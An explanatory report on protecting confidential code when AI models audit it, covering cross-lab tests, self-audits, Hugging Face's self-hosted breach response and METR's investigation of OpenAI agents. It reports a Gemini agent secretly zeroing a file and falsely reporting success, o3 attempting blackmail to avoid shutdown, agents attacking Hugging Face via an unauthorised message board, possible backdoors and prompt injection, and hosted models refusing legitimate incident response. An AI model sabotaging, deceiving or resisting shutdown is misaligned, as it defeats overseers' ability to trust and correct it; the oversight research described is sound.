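A security firm testing how renaming affects a model's code review should not rely on yes-or-no answers. Li and colleagues found that the share of C files in which Qwen2.5-14B reported any fault rose from 39 to 80 per cent after renaming. They had no fault-free files for comparison, so the model may simply have become more likely to report a fault, whether or not one existed.

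Security firms that rename parts of a client's code to disguise it from a model provider should use neutral names. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found that misleading names led models to give wrong answers with high confidence, although models trained to reason step by step were less affected. If an auditor disguised a password check as a date formatter, the model might miss a fault in the check.

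Renaming is also partly reversible. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) examines how well language models can recover the original names, and whether seeing more of the program helps. A function's purpose is often clear without its exact name. If a function compares a stored hash with one computed from the user's input and then opens a session, it is probably a login check. Renaming therefore hides whose code it is better than it hides how the code works.

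### Using a small local model as a filter

An auditor can keep the client's code on a local machine instead of editing it, and use a small model there to get advice from a hosted one. Agyemang and colleagues used a local model to sort requests into trivial and complex, and it classified only 38 per cent of the requests about code as simple enough to handle locally. An auditor could probably handle a smaller share locally, because the difficult questions are the main reason to use a stronger model.

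Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code*, trained a local model to reveal less private information in its questions to a hosted model. They started with questions that Qwen3.5-9B had asked while successfully repairing software. Another model rewrote each question to describe private functions and files by their role instead of their name. The researchers kept a rewrite only if it contained fewer private names and the repair still worked when rerun with the hosted model's new answer. They then trained the local model on the rewrites they kept.

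In a test on 500 real software issues with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the hosted adviser, a trained model reduced the average number of private names per question from 4.42 to 1.20. A simpler tool that replaced names with labels reduced it to 0.97, but still sent the code around the labels to the adviser. The trained model copied slightly less code than the simpler tool.

With access to the hosted model, the trained model solved 37.6 per cent of the issues, compared with 25.3 per cent for the untrained model alone. Almost all of the gain came from the training, because the trained model solved 36.2 per cent alone. It consulted the hosted model in only 7.4 per cent of its attempts. The experiment shows that a model can learn to ask more discreetly, but it gives little evidence that a local model can gain much of a hosted model's skill through discreet questions. The task was also easier than an audit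 in one respect, because each issue came with a description of the problem, which an auditor has to discover.

Telling the untrained model to protect private details worked badly. The model asked for help in 1.4 per cent of attempts, down from 4.8 per cent, and each question contained slightly more private names than before. Jiang and colleagues call this "privacy by silence". A firm that counted only the total number of names disclosed would see an improvement, but only because its agent asked for help less often.

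An abstract question can also disclose the finding itself. One of Jiang and colleagues' examples describes a stored key that is meant to belong to one user but clashes between different customers of the same service. The example names no function or file, but a provider that knows which client the account serves would learn about an unfixed fault in that client's product. An auditor could make questions harder to attribute by sending those for many clients through one account, but the same log would then contain all of those clients' material.

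## Providers that compete with the organisation being audited

Unlike most clients of a security firm, an AI laboratory often competes with the company that hosts the firm's auditing model, because other AI laboratories sell the strongest auditing models. If OpenAI audited its training code with Claude, Anthropic would receive the code and a list of its faults. Forbidding Anthropic to train on this material would not remove the commercial risk, since an engineer there could learn OpenAI's methods by reading the code.

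### The 2025 tests of each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. Both published their results on 27 August. Neither company gave the other source code or weights, so the tests were the confidential material most at risk.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It left out o3-pro, which did not work with the API its tools supported best, according to VentureBeat. Each company relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI described these safeguards only as "model-external", meaning that they operate around the model rather than being trained into it.

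OpenAI's tests of Claude sent Anthropic a good deal of information about how OpenAI looks for faults. One set took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, for roughly 1,200 prompts per model. Another put each model through 13 scenarios, 100 times each, to see whether it would cheat and then lie about it. A third set may have been more sensitive because it sent Anthropic's servers messages that might make ChatGPT ignore its instructions. Human testers had written these conversations while looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI replayed them word for word to Claude.

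Anthropic used Claude to write many of its tests. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report, describes thousands of simulated conversations. It also describes 50 investigations per model of about 100 turns each, or up to 20,000 turns across the four OpenAI models. OpenAI's servers had to process the messages sent to its models, but they did not need to receive Claude's scores or its plans for the next message. Anthropic later published evaluation materials, so some of the tests would have become public anyway.

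Each company reported some results that favoured the other's models. Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 on most measures. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests* reports that, in one test of whether a model would blackmail its operator to avoid being shut down, o3 tried in 9 per cent of samples and o4-mini in 1 per cent. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 per cent of questions in its tests of factual accuracy. They made few false statements as a result, but o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers in a test about real people.

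Some of the scores depended on the tester's methods. Claude scored slightly worse than o3 on the disguised questions, but when OpenAI's staff read the transcripts, they concluded that most of the gap came from errors by the automatic grader. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude for scoring and acknowledged that this could bias the results. It also used a test format that may have disadvantaged OpenAI's reasoning models. A company that sees only a rival's final scores cannot find such problems, so it needs the transcripts too.

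The two companies do not appear to have repeated the exercise, though The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that they had come close. According to the summary in 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the proposed contract would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones. Both would have promised not to keep the other's data from the tests. This would have addressed the exposure of test prompts, but neither company could easily have checked that the other kept its promise.

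*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the deal reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests two obstacles. A tester could use a rival model's answers to train a cheaper imitation (distillation), and a rival's written warning could become evidence in court if the developer released the model anyway. Both are plausible, but nobody involved has confirmed them. The companies were still discussing safety that month, when OpenAI told reporters that it was working on the subject with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Claims Journal, 2026).

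### Anthropic's withdrawal of access

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude after the tests but before the results were published. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) dates the announcement to 1 August 2025. Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, said that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5, in "a direct violation of our terms of service".

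OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety. The safety prompts covered subjects such as self-harm and defamation. OpenAI's Hannah Wong called such comparisons standard in the industry and said Anthropic's decision to revoke access was disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* includes her statement and Nulty's promise that OpenAI would keep API access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations". The Decoder noted that Anthropic left some questions about the arrangement unanswered.

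Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, told Zeff (2025) in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* that the withdrawal had nothing to do with the joint tests. Even so, the episode shows how hard it is to separate safety testing from competition. OpenAI used the results of its comparisons to adjust its own models. A company that asks Claude 500 questions about self-harm can use the answers to report a danger, to improve its own model's replies, or both, and the prompts would look the same to Anthropic in each case.

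A laboratory that audits itself with a rival's model also risks losing access partway through the audit. Anthropic's promise to OpenAI covers access to Claude for safety evaluations, a term that most naturally means tests of Claude. The promise less clearly covers using Claude to inspect OpenAI's code.

### What the terms allow

The main providers all restrict competitors. The table gives the wording in force in 2025, so a laboratory should check for later changes before starting an audit.

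| Terms | What customers may not do | Exception for safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, commercial | Use the service to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" | None |
| OpenAI, business | Use outputs to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with our products and services" | None, though OpenAI allowed some classifiers for internal use |
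| Google, Gemini API | Use the service to "develop models that compete with the Services" | None |

A laboratory that tests a rival's model and publishes the scores is not building anything, so it has a good argument that these clauses don't apply. The argument is weaker if the laboratory uses a rival's model to audit its own. If Claude found a fault in OpenAI's training code and OpenAI fixed it, Claude would have helped to improve a competing model. Using Claude's grades as a training signal would be even closer to what Anthropic prohibits.

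Hiring an outside auditor may not avoid the problem, because Anthropic's terms also barred customers from helping anyone else do what the clause forbids. The auditor should get written permission that names the laboratory and states what it may do with the findings. However, asking for permission reveals the audit to a competitor.

### The dispute over a CRISPR-like discovery

A provider can also become a competitor after a customer has started sharing material with it. Anthropic, for example, formed a biology research group in the spring of 2026. On 23 September it announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system associated with repeated stretches of DNA, in a pattern resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude did this "with only high-level direction from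 our scientists". About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours.

*Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's discovery "essentially the same finding" as his team's. The team had shared its unpublished research with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

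Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, according to a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If both statements are true, the Copenhagen conversations could not have reached the search by either of the most obvious routes. But the evidence for these statements is in Anthropic's records, which the Copenhagen team cannot inspect.

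The overlap is more suspicious the less likely it was to happen by chance. Suppose an observer initially puts the chance of a leak at 1 per cent and assumes that a leak would certainly have led to the same finding. If an independent search of the same databases had a 20 per cent chance of reaching it anyway, the overlap should raise the observer's estimate to only about 5 per cent. If the search had a 1 per cent chance, the estimate should rise to about 50 per cent. A search by 950 agents makes coincidence more likely, and so does the number of biologists who use Claude, since any of them might have recognised the result.

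Several kinds of evidence could narrow the question:

- **Dates.** If Anthropic had finished training the model before the Copenhagen team shared its work, the model could not have learned the finding from those conversations.
- **Training records.** An independent examiner could search the training data for distinctive phrases or DNA sequences from the conversations. The examiner would also need to check whether the team's accounts allowed training.
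- **Access logs.** A complete log would show whether any employee had opened the conversations. It would have to cover engineers and safety reviewers as well as the biology team.
- **The agents' transcripts.** The scientists' instructions and the agents' first mentions of the enzymes would show who chose the direction of the search. This evidence bears most directly on Mestre's own explanation.
- **A second search.** Anthropic could give the same instructions to a model whose training ended before the team shared its work. If that model found the enzymes too, coincidence would become much more believable. A failure would prove little, because an older model might simply be less capable.

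Whoever makes these checks would have to see both parties' confidential material. The Copenhagen team should have its own dated copies of what it sent, but only Anthropic can supply the rest. A laboratory that suspected a rival of learning from its audit would face the same difficulty. It could prepare by recording everything it sends and securing a contractual right for an independent examiner to inspect the provider's logs.

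### Auditing with one's own model

A laboratory can avoid exposing its secrets to a rival by using its own model as the auditor. The code and findings then stay on systems it already trusts with its weights. The laboratory needs no competitor's permission, and it can use a model it has not yet released. Auditing entirely by hand is becoming less practical. A researcher quoted in Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) said that AI agents produce too much activity for people to monitor without more AI.

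A laboratory that audits its models with its own model has an interest in a good result, and the auditing model may share the faults it is supposed to find. Anthropic uses Claude in its safety research and has described the worst case, in which Claude plants bugs or designs flawed experiments so that the next model turns out less safe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of catastrophe from such behaviour in Anthropic's models to be very low but not negligible. Their evidence included the company's own audits of Claude. To rely less on its own judgement, Anthropic asked a separate internal team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review the report, and gave both additional evidence.

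Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested a situation close to self-audit. In a fictional project, Google DeepMind used Gemini 3.1 Pro as a research agent, and Gemini objected to an experiment that would change how a model described itself. In one run, it noticed that the training program would load a saved file without checking it, and replaced the file's numbers with zeros. This left the experiment with no effect, but Gemini reported that the run had completed normally. It admitted the change only when the project's leader asked direct questions.

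Gemini secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 did so once in 20, and the ten other models, which included several versions of Claude, never did. This is weak evidence about how often such sabotage would happen in practice, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced it and refined this one mainly against Gemini and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini's output also included a remark in 12 runs that it might be in a test. A model that never interfered in 20 runs could still have a true interference rate of up to 16 per cent, according to the method Lynch and colleagues used for their error margins.

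In other simulations, models mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. That would be a serious problem in an audit where one copy of a model grades another. Lynch and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to classify the runs, so Anthropic's models were graded by another company's model. However, GPT-5.5 was also one of the models under test, so it still graded its own runs.

A laboratory can divide its own audit in a similar way, using its own model to examine source code and unfixed faults and sending a rival's model only transcripts of invented scenarios, which reveal much less. The rival would still learn something about the laboratory's testing methods, as in the 2025 exercise.

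An outside body can also test the auditing model separately. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses a simulated laboratory to check whether models sabotage safety research. The four models it tested included Claude Opus 4.1. Outside evaluators have no competing model to sell, though Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that using them does not remove every doubt about independence.

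A good score in such a test doesn't show that the laboratory gave its model the right files or reported everything it found. Outsiders can check some of this by choosing the files themselves and planting faults in them. If the model reports all 20 planted faults, the outsiders can be 95 per cent confident that it would find at least 86 per cent of faults of the same kind. The laboratory's staff should not know where the faults are, and the outsiders need to see the model's report before anyone at the laboratory edits it.

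## Hugging Face's use of a self-hosted model after its 2026 breach

An organisation without its own frontier model can still keep audit material in house by running an open-weight model on its own machines. Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, used this approach in July 2026 while investigating an attack on its systems. This was an emergency response rather than an audit, but it involved similar material, a long log containing exploit code and references to stolen credentials.

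The attacker was an autonomous system of AI agents, which accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its site. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, did not identify the model behind the agents. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published in August, attributed most of the activity to an internal-only research model. METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour separately.

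### Why Hugging Face switched models

The attackers' log contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face wanted AI agents to read all of it, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The agents also had to extract indicators of compromise, which are traces an intruder leaves, such as network addresses.

Hugging Face first sent this material to hosted frontier models through commercial APIs. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. In Hugging Face's words, the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Redacting the attack commands would not have helped, because they were the evidence the model had to read.

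Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own infrastructure. No provider could block the work, and Hugging Face noted that self-hosting also kept the attackers' data and the credentials referenced in it inside the company's environment.

Hugging Face reported that the agents did in hours what would usually take days. The company did not time people doing the same work, but the estimate is plausible. At one minute per event, 17,000 events would take one person about 283 hours, or a team of five about seven working days. The disclosure gives no error rate for the agents' work.

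Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this story because its business depends on open models. It did not name the models that refused or publish the blocked prompts. Still, providers acknowledge that legitimate security work can trigger their safeguards, which is why Anthropic has a verification programme for such work. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, warning that a provider may also flag the account of a customer who submits malicious code. A company under attack could then lose access for its other work too.

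Hugging Face advised defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to vet it before an incident. Four days after the disclosure, two of its employees published a guide to doing so, *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier and Hernández Calabrés, 2026).

The company added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", but David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, used it as one. Forlini reports that Sacks saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models do not refuse. His argument is stronger if attackers can download an equally capable model, because refusals then mainly hinder defenders. If the best hosted models are several months ahead, refusals keep that extra ability from some attackers for a time. Sacks commented before OpenAI identified the attackers as models running with reduced safeguards,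 and that finding is a reason to keep safeguards on powerful models.

### What trusted access changes

OpenAI did not discuss the refusals directly in its announcement, but it added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme and encouraged other defenders to apply. According to Fortune (2026), this gave Hugging Face a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions on security work. Anthropic's Mythos models fill a similar role for its approved partners.

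These programmes reduce refusals, but users still send their material to the provider. If Hugging Face had used a trusted account from the start, it would still have sent the provider its attack logs and any credentials in them. OpenAI's programme does not automatically give members zero data retention, so the provider might also have stored this data.

If Hugging Face had used a trusted OpenAI account, it would have sent its evidence to the company whose models were attacking it, without either company realising it. This might have helped OpenAI recognise the activity sooner. But a victim normally wants to decide when the party responsible for an attack sees the evidence, particularly if the victim may later sue.

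A company would also have to be approved for trusted access before it needs it. Even approved access can end for reasons unrelated to the customer. According to Forlini, the US government used export controls in June 2026 to block the distribution of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after receiving reports that users could bypass Fable's safeguards. A company's own copy of an open-weight model keeps working in such a situation.

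An auditor can use both local and commercial models. Mari DeGrazia, who teaches digital forensics at the SANS Institute, recommends this in *When Frontier Models Say No*. She favours local models for private data and large volumes of logs, and commercial models for tasks that need them, and notes that many workflows can switch between the two. Her course teaches the use of local models, so she too has a stake in the subject.

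### How much memory a model needs

The main technical obstacle to self-hosting is memory. A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the fast memory of the processors that run it, usually graphics processors (GPUs). The model also needs working memory, called the key-value cache, for the text it is currently reading:

memory ≈ parameters × bytes per parameter + tokens of context × bytes per token.

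Developers often publish weights at two bytes per parameter. Quantization saves space by storing each parameter less precisely, in one byte or half a byte. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 40 billion of them for each token. This makes it faster but doesn't reduce the memory it needs, because the next token may require different parameters.

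vLLM's *zai-org/GLM-5.2*, a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, and Phala Cloud's *GLM-5.2-W4AFP8* (2026), which describes a compressed version, give the sizes and hardware in this table.

| Bytes per parameter | Size by the formula | Published size | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,507 GB | | More than one eight-GPU server |
| 1 | 753 GB | 755 GB | Eight H200 GPUs (1,128 GB), with about 500,000 tokens of context |
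| About ½ | 377 GB | 368 GB (Phala Cloud) or 465 GB (NVIDIA) | Phala Cloud's version: eight H100 GPUs (640 GB) with about 400,000 tokens, or eight H200s with 1 million |

Vultr, a cloud company, measured the working memory for GLM-5, an earlier model of nearly the same design. With the weights loaded, each of eight GPUs had 64.49 GiB left, enough for 691,392 tokens, which works out to about 100 kilobytes per token on each GPU. An audit session that opens 25 files of 4,000 tokens each would therefore use about 10 GB per GPU. Storing the working memory at lower precision roughly halves its size.

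One server with room for 500,000 tokens could hold about five such sessions at once. The codebase in the running example has 20 million tokens, 20 times GLM-5.2's maximum context, so an agent would still have to read it in parts, as it would with a hosted model. Phala Cloud's version generates up to 118 tokens a second for a single user. At that speed, a 1,000-token finding takes about nine seconds to write.

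Compression seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. NVIDIA (2026) compared its half-byte version of GLM-5.2 with the one-byte version on five tests of science, coding and other skills, and no score changed by more than one percentage point. None of those tests measured how well the model finds vulnerabilities, so an auditor should try the compressed model on code with planted faults before relying on it.

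Smaller models fit on one workstation. A reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether Qwen 3.6 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, would be enough to analyse such an attack. Uncompressed, at two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 54 GB. NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a desktop machine, has 128 GB of memory, according to Tracecat, which makes software for security teams. That would leave 74 GB for context and other programs. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 13.5 GB and would fit on a 24 GB graphics card with about 10 GB to spare.

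Another reader replied that four of these desktop machines could run GLM-5.2 itself. Together they would have 512 GB of memory, enough for a 465 GB version of the model with little room for context. They would be much slower than a server, but that may not matter for an audit that runs overnight.

To run the model without any outside connection, an organisation needs to prepare while it is still online. Tracecat's instructions amount to the following steps:

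1. Copy the weights, the model's configuration and its tokenizer (the file that defines how to cut text into tokens) to internal storage.
2. Copy the software that runs the model, along with everything it depends on.
3. Set up internal versions of any services the agent needs, such as a database and a login system.
4. Check that the agent can load and reach the model using only these copies.
5. Block outgoing connections, and only then give the agent confidential material.

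An organisation that waits until an attack to begin these steps may have to download hundreds of gigabytes over a network it no longer trusts.

### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

In July 2026, open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best hosted models at hacking tasks, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that GLM-5.2's performance on 70 narrow tasks was closest to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. The gap was somewhat longer when models had to break into a simulated network over many steps. A full code audit also takes many steps, so the upper end of the four-to-seven-month range is probably the safer estimate.

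The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result. It judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out six months before GLM-5.2.

Finding flaws in source code is closer to an auditor's work than breaking into networks is, and GLM-5.2 did relatively well at it. Semgrep tested the model on insecure direct object references, which are faults that let one user open another's records by changing an identifier in a request. Cyber Security News reports that GLM-5.2 had an F1 score of 39 per cent, compared with 32 to 37 per cent for Claude Code. F1 combines the share of real flaws a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. If both shares were 39 per cent, the model would miss 61 of every 100 flaws, and an auditor would check about 2.6 reports for each real flaw found. The test covered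 only one type of fault, and both systems scored too low for an auditor to rely on either alone.

*GLM-5.2-W4AFP8* includes Z.ai's own figures for general programming, which are mixed. SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE test models on software-engineering tasks.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Hosted models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 narrow hacking tasks (AISI) | | Closest to Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months behind |
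| Hacking ability (CAISI) | | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months behind |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | | Similar to GPT-5.2 | About 6 months behind |
| Access faults in code (Semgrep) | 39% | Claude Code, 32–37% | 2–7 points ahead |
| SWE-bench Pro (Z.ai) | 62.1 | Claude Opus 4.8, 69.2; GPT-5.5, 58.6 | 7.1 points behind; 3.5 ahead |
| DeepSWE (Z.ai) | 46.2 | Claude Opus 4.8, 58; GPT-5.5, 70 | 11.8 points behind; 23.8 behind |

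Open models improved again over the summer. In July, Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3, which performed better than GLM-5.2 on hacking tests, according to Aspen Digital. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest hosted models.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Z.ai's figures in SemiAnalysis, it scored 84.5 on CyberGym, up from 77.2 for GLM-5.2, and 54.4 on ExploitBench, up from 24.4. CyberGym tests whether a model can find and trigger a fault in source code it is given, while ExploitBench tests whether it can turn a known fault into a working attack. The CyberGym gain, though smaller, is therefore more relevant to most code audits. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so a server that can run one should have enough memory for the other.

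Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time, an auditor could use the model only by sending material to Z.ai, so the auditor could not have kept that material from an outside provider.

Hosted models have also advanced since these tests, and Anthropic had released two newer versions of Fable by November. If the gap was still four to seven months in December, the best open model an auditor could use would only match hosted models from between May and August. An audit with that model can still find many serious faults, but an attacker with a newer model might find some that the audit missed.

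A more capable model can be less useful if it refuses too many requests. Suppose a hosted model would find 80 of 100 faults in a codebase and a self-hosted model would find 60. If the hosted model's refusals are spread evenly across the faults, it will find fewer than the self-hosted model once it refuses more than a quarter of the requests. The hosted models Hugging Face tried blocked the log analysis, so their higher scores on other tests didn't help.

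### Proprietary models on the customer's premises

Some companies that keep their weights secret will still install a model outside their own data centres. The arrangements below date from 2024 and 2025, so buyers should check the current terms.

Google and Mistral have offered businesses models to run on their own hardware. In August 2025 Google made its Gemini models generally available on Google Distributed Cloud, which customers can run in their own data centres without an internet connection. The French company Mistral sells licences to run its models on customers' own servers, and announced in May 2025 that its Mistral Medium 3 could run on as few as four GPUs.

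OpenAI and Anthropic have supplied isolated systems mainly to governments. Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 in a disconnected cloud for US intelligence agencies in 2024, and in January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Anthropic introduced Claude Gov in June 2025 for US national-security agencies working in classified environments. Ordinary businesses have used both companies' leading models as hosted services, although OpenAI published two smaller open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025.

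A disconnected installation keeps prompts away from the model's developer. The developer still has to protect its weights from the customer, so the customer usually can't inspect or modify the model as it could an open-weight model. A government cloud may run on machines owned by a company such as Microsoft, in which case the agency using it has to trust that company's security-cleared staff.

Installing a standard proprietary model on a company's own premises doesn't remove the refusals its developer trained into it, so the company could still run into the same refusals as Hugging Face. Anthropic said that its Claude Gov models refuse less often when they handle classified material, but a private auditor can't buy them. An auditor should test the exact version on offer with realistic attack logs before signing a contract.

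### The risks of running a model yourself

Running a Chinese model locally does not send data to China. Customers of Z.ai's API send the company every prompt, but Z.ai receives nothing from a model running on a server with no outgoing connection. The concern with downloaded weights is what the model might do on the auditor's machine.

A developer could train a model to ignore a particular kind of fault, and nobody can detect this by reading the model's weights. Hugging Face reported no sign of this in GLM-5.2. Testing a model on planted faults would expose a general weakness, but might miss behaviour that only a rare phrase or coding style triggers. An auditor could have a second model from an unrelated developer examine the most important files, since two developers are unlikely to have hidden the same blind spot in their models.

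An attacker could also plant instructions in the code under audit to take control of the agent. None of the publicly available attacks that CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2, and CAISI judged it probably more resistant than other open-weight models. Blocking outgoing connections limits the damage if a newer attack succeeds.

A model's files can be dangerous too. GreenGeeks, a web-hosting company, warns that files in pickle, a common format for storing models, can run code as soon as a program opens them. Phala Cloud distributes its version of GLM-5.2 in a safer format, safetensors, which stores only data. But both its instructions and NVIDIA's start the model with the `--trust-remote-code` option, which lets Python code supplied with the model run on the server. The auditor should review that code, or remove the option if the model works without it.

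Some clients cannot accept a Chinese model, however carefully the auditor isolates it. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, to its Entity List. The listing restricts what others may supply to the company. It does not by itself forbid using the company's published weights, but a cautious procurement office may still refuse them. In February 2025 Australia ordered government bodies to remove products made by DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, from their systems. American rules could become stricter. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models.

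An auditor who avoids Chinese models may have to accept a weaker one. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 56.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 81.0 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. SemiAnalysis cautions that each developer ran the test with its own setup, so the difference is only a rough guide. For a client that bans Chinese models, a proprietary model installed on its premises may be the better choice.

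Self-hosting also makes the operator responsible for security that a provider would handle. GreenGeeks describes a flaw, disclosed in May 2026, that let outsiders read the memory of unpatched model servers, including users' prompts and access keys. In a sample of servers exposed to the internet that August, only 7 per cent ran the latest stable version of the software. A small audit firm with an unpatched server could expose a client's code to far more people than a provider that keeps logs for 30 days would.

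Hugging Face kept its evidence within the company, whose systems intruders had just breached. It rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, so copies of the old credentials no longer worked. It could not invalidate copies of source code or personal data in the same way. An organisation preparing for an attack should therefore keep its auditing model on a separate network from the systems it may have to investigate, with different passwords and administrators.

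## The outside investigation conducted at OpenAI's offices

An auditor can keep confidential material away from other companies by working at the audited organisation's offices and using that organisation's own model. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did this in the summer of 2026 with Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research, who joined them as a METR contractor, when they investigated the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used an OpenAI model for most of the reading (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models.

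### What the investigators could examine

On 29 July OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI deployed them or meant to release them?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
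7. Did the hacking test they were taking contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The first six resemble questions METR had proposed for such incidents. The agreement left out others from that proposal, such as how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the full extent of the break-in. OpenAI set the period covered as 26 June to 13 July, although its agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that.

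The evidence was mainly agents' transcripts and the contents of a message board the agents had set up without permission. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for data. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

OpenAI first planned a single two-day visit and supplied about 80 transcripts it had selected. By the end of that visit the investigators had about 285. On a second visit they tested whether these transcripts were enough by picking random messages from the board and looking for the agents that wrote them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

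OpenAI then invited the investigators back a third time and gave them about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple keyword search, some of which they already had. In the combined set of about 1,300, they found the likely author of 99 out of 100 random messages from the message board. An audited organisation that chooses the files can mislead an auditor without altering any of them. Checking the files against a second record is a good defence when the auditor has one. If OpenAI had withheld the message board, the investigators would have had no easy way to tell that their first set was missing most of the activity.

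The investigators never got access to the model that about 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on. OpenAI calls it a "highly-persistent internal model", and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as a research prototype not intended for release. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack, and told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the model had done but couldn't run it again under different conditions.

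### The model that read the transcripts

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. Some readers complained, correctly, that one of the models under investigation had analysed the evidence. Sol agents, often directing teams of other Sol agents, searched the transcripts and selected excerpts for people to read. They ran 12 sweeps over the full set, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. A related OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted messages by project.

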